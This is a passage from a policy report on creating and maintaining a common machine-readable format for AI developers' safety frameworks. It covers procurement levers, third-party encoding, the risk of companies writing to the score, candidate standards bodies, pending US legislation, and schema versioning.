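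Conference organisers can refuse a dataset paper that comes without a datasheet, but they have no such power over a company's policy. They could ask researchers who compare frameworks to release their results in the common format. It would then be easier to combine Stelling and colleagues' findings with Zhu's, and the next team wouldn't have to start from the PDFs.

Buyers have more influence. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires federal agencies that want to buy a large language model to ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies should make these requirements material to the contract, so that they can cancel it if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. An agency could also ask for a link to the safety framework's record with almost no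 extra work.

The current policy wouldn't get developers to adopt the format, however. It aims to keep ideological bias out of the government's AI, doesn't mention safety frameworks, and prescribes no format for the cards. Many agencies buy through resellers, who can pass on only what the developer gives them. Hickok (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, also criticises the policy for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The policy expires after two years unless OMB extends it, and OMB cancelled the software statements six weeks after issuing it, so companies have reason to doubt that any federal paperwork requirement will last.

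Third-party encoding is the quickest route because it doesn't require developers' permission. If two people independently encoded each of the fourteen or so existing documents, at 60 hours per document each, the work would take about 1,680 hours, or roughly a year for one person. Language models could shorten that considerably. Third-party encoding also has small precedents. Hugging Face's staff wrote at least four of the cards that Bhat and colleagues examined, on behalf of the models' creators, and small companies paid outside firms to tag their XBRL filings.

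Outside encoders can misread a framework, and a group that campaigns against AI companies might read every ambiguous sentence in the least favourable way. The encoders should therefore send each developer its draft and allow, say, 30 days for corrections. If the developer doesn't answer, the published record should give the date of the invitation and note that no reply came. A developer that never published a record might just have been busy, but one that didn't correct a draft of its own commitments has either accepted the draft or preferred not to clarify. A developer that compared poorly with others because of an encoder's mistake would have a strong reason to reply.

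This route should come first because it would test the format on real frameworks before anyone asks a legislature to require it, and the agreed records would give regulators an example to copy. But outsiders can't supply what the frameworks leave out, such as what a company means by "deployment", so developers will eventually have to take part.

### Box-ticking and writing to the score

A standard form may lead companies to fill in boxes instead of managing risk. OMB complained that the software rules had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Evidence from model cards supports this concern. Hugging Face gave its users a template and training materials but didn't check what they uploaded. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards that Bhat and colleagues read discussed ethics or bias.

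A completed section of a model card may contain little information. Two cards that would both be marked as discussing ethics can differ in how much they explain. Under ethical considerations, one company's card says the developers tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but it doesn't explain what counted as demographic data or whether anyone checked the results for bias. Salesforce's card for its language model CTRL describes reviews by outsiders before release and the steps the company took to limit misuse.

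Adopting the format should take little work for a company that already has good practices. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes that SAFECode, the industry group he directs, didn't find the federal software statements especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme already produces most of the evidence. SAFECode's main objection was that the government asked for too little. Lipner speaks for companies that presumably have such programmes, and a small vendor might disagree. But most developers of frontier models are not small, and a developer that already tests before internal use would only need to write down when it does so.

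Large developers also have more reason to tick boxes carefully in a safety framework than on a Hugging Face card, because California can penalise them for breaking their own frameworks.

Writing a framework to raise its score is harder to prevent, because it requires no false statement. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. Any of them could add the sentence "An internal audit team reviews our compliance with this framework" and give the job to two people with no access to test results. The sentence would be true, and the score would go up. Large companies with experienced legal and policy staff would be much better at this than the volunteers who write most model cards. The forum post on structured model cards asks readers how they would game its scheme. Before publishing the schema, designers should ask people who have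 written frameworks the same question.

Leaving out an overall score would help, though outsiders can always calculate their own. Each record could also link to evidence, such as the audit team's terms of reference, which would make a two-person audit team easier to spot. An auditor wouldn't need to check every promise. If a framework has 60 promises and the company has done nothing about 12 of them, an auditor who asks for proof of 10 promises picked at random has about a 91% chance of including at least one of the 12.

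## Maintaining the format as a standard

Once companies have published records, someone has to maintain the schema. Developers will write about risks the schema has no terms for, people encoding the frameworks will ask whether "we will strive to" counts as a promise, and an auditor may need a definition that was removed years earlier. The maintainer's decisions can make a company look better or worse, so companies will care who the maintainer is.

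### Five possible owners

| Owner | Speed | Independence from developers | Legal standing | Who may take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National body, such as NIST | Over a year to a first public draft | High, but it answers to its government | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it | Anyone may comment |
| ISO/IEC | Usually years | Moderate: countries vote, but companies supply many of the experts | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it | Experts, through national committees |
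| Frontier Model Forum | Possibly months | Low | None of its own | Member companies |
| MLCommons | Possibly months | Mixed | None of its own | Companies and researchers who join |
| Regulator | Depends on the legislature | High | Can be compulsory within its territory | The public may comment, but the regulator decides |

If the Frontier Model Forum maintained the format, it could quickly settle what the frameworks mean, because its members include several of the companies that wrote them. But those companies would also be deciding how to describe themselves, and they could vote to delete the value `left_open` if they found it embarrassing. MLCommons already maintains Croissant and a schema for safety tests, but AI developers can join it too, so its rules would have to stop them from outvoting everyone else on definitions.

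A regulator could make the format compulsory, but California, New York, Illinois and the EU might then each maintain their own version. A federal law could reduce the number of versions. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would replace the three states' frontier laws with federal rules on risk plans, incident reports and outside verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill's discussion draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

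Any law that required the format would have to specify a version. If it always required the newest version, the format's owner could change companies' legal duties by publishing a new one. If it named a fixed version, companies would have to use it until legislators amended the law. A regulator could avoid both problems by reviewing each major version and announcing when it takes effect.

NIST is independent of developers but not of the White House. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI, had its new title by the next day. The order changes the name of AI but not its legal definition. But NIST plans to send its documentation templates to an international committee that still uses "AI system" and "AI model",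 so even the change of name could cause confusion.

A consortium should probably maintain the format, with a cap on developers' votes, and send the parts that have stopped changing to ISO/IEC. SPDX, a format for software inventories, has a similar history. ISO and IEC adopted version 2.2.1 as an international standard in 2021, while the Linux Foundation kept developing the format and added AI fields in 2024. Keeping the standard stable meant that the ISO edition lacked those fields.

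### NIST's templates as a worked route

NIST's draft templates for documenting datasets and models show how a proposal can become an international standard. NIST started the project because people repeatedly said that AI standards must arrive before practices fragment, but also need experts who don't usually sit on standards committees. Because it is hard to do both, NIST writes a nearly complete proposal with public input, called a "zero draft", and hands it to a standards committee. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) lists this among several new approaches to speeding up standards.

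| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | NIST announces the project |
| September 2025 | NIST publishes an outline and takes comments until 17 October |
| July 2026 | NIST publishes the first full draft |
| 16 September 2026 | Comments close |
| No date set | NIST publishes a final version and submits it to INCITS/AI, the American committee |
| No date set | INCITS/AI decides whether to propose it to SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI |
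| No date set | SC 42 decides whether to accept it, and can then rewrite it |

NIST doesn't appear to have taken any further public step since the comments closed. It took 16 months to reach a full draft, and the formal process has not begun. In the last ten of those months, Anthropic published five versions of its policy.

NIST also doesn't expect to maintain the document once the committees have it. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) said the agency expected to have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor. By July, Amironesei and Dunietz wrote that NIST "expects to contribute heavily", though still as one of many contributors. A framework format that took this route would need someone else to answer encoders' questions in the meantime.

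#### What commenters asked for

The US Chamber of Commerce and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) commented on the 2025 outline, so NIST had their views when it wrote the full draft. The source for the Chamber's requests is Richards, and the source for CDT's is CADE's summary, *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

| Request | What the July 2026 draft does |
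|---|---|
| Chamber: use less prescriptive language | Requires only one field in each base template |
| Chamber: leave out training settings | Still suggests them, in an optional field |
| Chamber: explain how "artifacts", a word it associates with audits, relate to public documents | Defines the term and asks reviewers for a better one |
| CDT: cover whole systems, or at least commit to doing so later | Leaves systems to future work |
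| CDT: treat governance as more than a minor topic | Makes governance a recommended field |

These results don't prove that either group changed NIST's mind, since many others commented too. The Chamber also wanted NIST to build on existing model cards and on ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. CDT asked for practical advice on what to document first and how often to update it.

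CDT's request about systems matters most for safety frameworks, because many of the safeguards that developers promise are outside the model. CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact, and said it had found several research frameworks for documenting whole systems. Amironesei and Dunietz cite a "dearth of literature for standardization to build on". CDT thinks a few research proposals are enough to start from, but NIST wants more agreement first. NIST invites suggestions for future zero drafts but wants topics that are "mature enough for standardization", so it might well turn down safety frameworks for the same reason.

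#### The bill on a documentation template

The U.S. Congress may give NIST a second, overlapping task. The *READ AI Models Act* (H.R. 6461) would have NIST run a pilot programme to produce a structured template for documenting AI models. The House Science Committee approved it 35–0 in late June 2026. At the same session, the committee advanced a bill to write the federal AI standards office into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). According to Saxena, none of the AI bills the committee had cleared from a larger package had reached the House floor by 17 September. H.R. 6461 seems to be waiting too. Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the package, said its pieces could be combined into one bill for a vote in December.

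The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6461* (2026), which the House Science Committee adopted, lists information the template may include, such as the model's name, developer, release date, languages and test results on public safety. It also lists a "model specification", which covers the hidden instructions a model receives before a user types anything, any constitution used in training, and the guidance developers gave to human raters. The list doesn't include safety frameworks, although NIST's director could add them.

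The office of McBride, the bill's sponsor, compares the template to a nutrition label and says that developers could use it voluntarily. In its summary of the bill, the office also promises a pilot tool to help people generate the documentation. The committee's text has no such tool, though a good one might do more for adoption than another template. One amendment bars "foreign countries of concern" from taking part, presumably including China, which has a vote in SC 42.

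NIST would have 12 months from the start of the pilot to publish the template and report to Congress on whether the pilot worked. Even if the bill became law in December 2026 and NIST began at once, the template might not appear until December 2027. The pilot also depends on Congress funding it.

### Changing the schema without breaking old records

A version number can warn users how disruptive a change will be.

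| Change to version 1.0 | New version | Effect on existing records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a typing error in a definition | 1.0.1 | None |
| Add an optional field or a new permitted value | 1.1 | Still valid |
| Retire a field | 1.2 | Still valid, but new records shouldn't use the field |
| Make a field compulsory, or change what a value means | 2.0 | Somebody must convert them |

Each record should state which version of the schema it follows, so that a validator can apply the right rules. The schema version is separate from the framework's version number, because a company can rewrite its promises without any change to the schema.

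Older software also has to handle newer records. A program written for version 1.0 won't recognise a value added in 1.1, and it should treat that value as `other` instead of rejecting the record. New fields are harder to handle because the schema rejects unknown names to catch misspellings, so the program should fetch the schema named in the record before reporting an error.

A retired field stays in the published schema, with a retirement date and a pointer to its replacement, because old records still contain it. Nobody should ever reuse its name for something else. If version 2.0 reused `deadline` for the date of an audit, a program that combined old and new records would mix up two kinds of date without reporting an error.

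Renaming a term can disrupt software. NASA is replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" on its websites and in some of its IT systems. According to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, an internal schedule describes at least one planned update as "a breaking change" that will disrupt existing software. The technology is the same, so programs probably look things up by the old name. If the schema gives each term a permanent identifier and treats the name as display text, its owner can rename a term without breaking software that uses the identifier.

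#### Adding a new risk domain

Suppose the shared list of risk domains in version 1.0 contains `cbrn`, `cyberattack` and `other`. Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation as a risk, so the format's owner adds `harmful_manipulation` in version 1.1. Developers don't have to change their records, because each record keeps the developer's own label. The owner only updates the mapping file that links those labels to the shared list. The three companies below are invented.

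| Developer's own label | Mapping in version 1.0 | Mapping in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Example Lab: "Voter manipulation" | `other` | `subset-of` `harmful_manipulation` |
| Third Lab: "Cyberattacks and influence operations" | `superset-of` `cyberattack` | The same, plus `intersects-with` `harmful_manipulation` |
| Rival Lab: no label on this subject | No entry | `not_checked`, until someone rereads the framework |

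Software can find Example Lab's row by searching for `other`, but that search would miss Third Lab, whose label already had a match, so someone has to reread every label and definition. With twelve companies and about five risk domains each, that is about 60 short passages.

Rival Lab's framework may cover manipulation under a heading about something else. If a program automatically entered `not_stated`, it would record an omission by the company that nobody had checked.

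The update could also create a false trend. A search for manipulation returns no companies the day before the release and two the day after, so a chart might show two companies adding promises that month, although neither had changed its text. Each row in the mapping file therefore needs two dates, one for when the developer's text took effect and one for when the owner recoded it. Charts of companies' behaviour should use the date the text took effect.

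Splitting a domain takes more work. Anthropic's thresholds now cover chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones, so the owner might replace `cbrn` with two narrower terms in version 2.0. A rule can convert any label marked `equivalent-to` `cbrn`, because a domain that matches the whole includes both parts. A person has to read the definition of any label marked `subset-of` `cbrn`, because it might belong to either part or overlap both.

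### Whether to standardise now or wait

One argument for waiting to standardise is that developers are still working out their basic concepts. A standard that had copied Anthropic's February 2026 threshold for automated research would have been out of date within two months, and ISO's five-yearly reviews would have been far too infrequent to keep it current. Bender and Friedman likewise advised against standardising data statements too early.

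Waiting also has drawbacks. Model cards spread without an enforced standard, and developers ended up using hundreds of different section names. Once companies have built software and habits around their own formats, they have a reason to resist a common one. New York and Illinois will start collecting disclosure statements in 2027. If each state designs its own form, those forms could become the standard by default, whether or not they suit anyone else.

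The two sides are partly talking about different fields in the format. Identifiers, dates, source passages and the difference between "will" and "may" don't depend on how anyone defines a dangerous model, so a standard could fix them now. Risk domains, thresholds and standards of proof are still changing and belong in a vocabulary that the format's owner can revise several times a year. NIST's outline suggested a similar division for its own templates, with one standard for the fields and a second for detailed guidance, as ISO and IEC have done for information security.

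Profiles partly ease the conflict. Illinois could publish a profile that requires details of its yearly audits without waiting for California to agree, and a few developers could try out fields for automated research and drop them if they failed. Amironesei and Dunietz already invite organisations to test profiles of NIST's draft before it is final. But under NIST's rules a profile can't contradict the base template, so it can't correct a mistake there, which is a good reason to keep the compulsory core small.

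Rival profiles can also bring back the incompatibility the standard was meant to remove. If one profile counts safety testing as internal use and another doesn't, two records can use `before_internal_use` to mean different things. The owner could limit this by keeping a public register of profiles and requiring each new profile to reuse an existing definition or explain why it can't. If several profiles use the same field for a year without changing it, the owner would have good evidence that the field is ready for the core.
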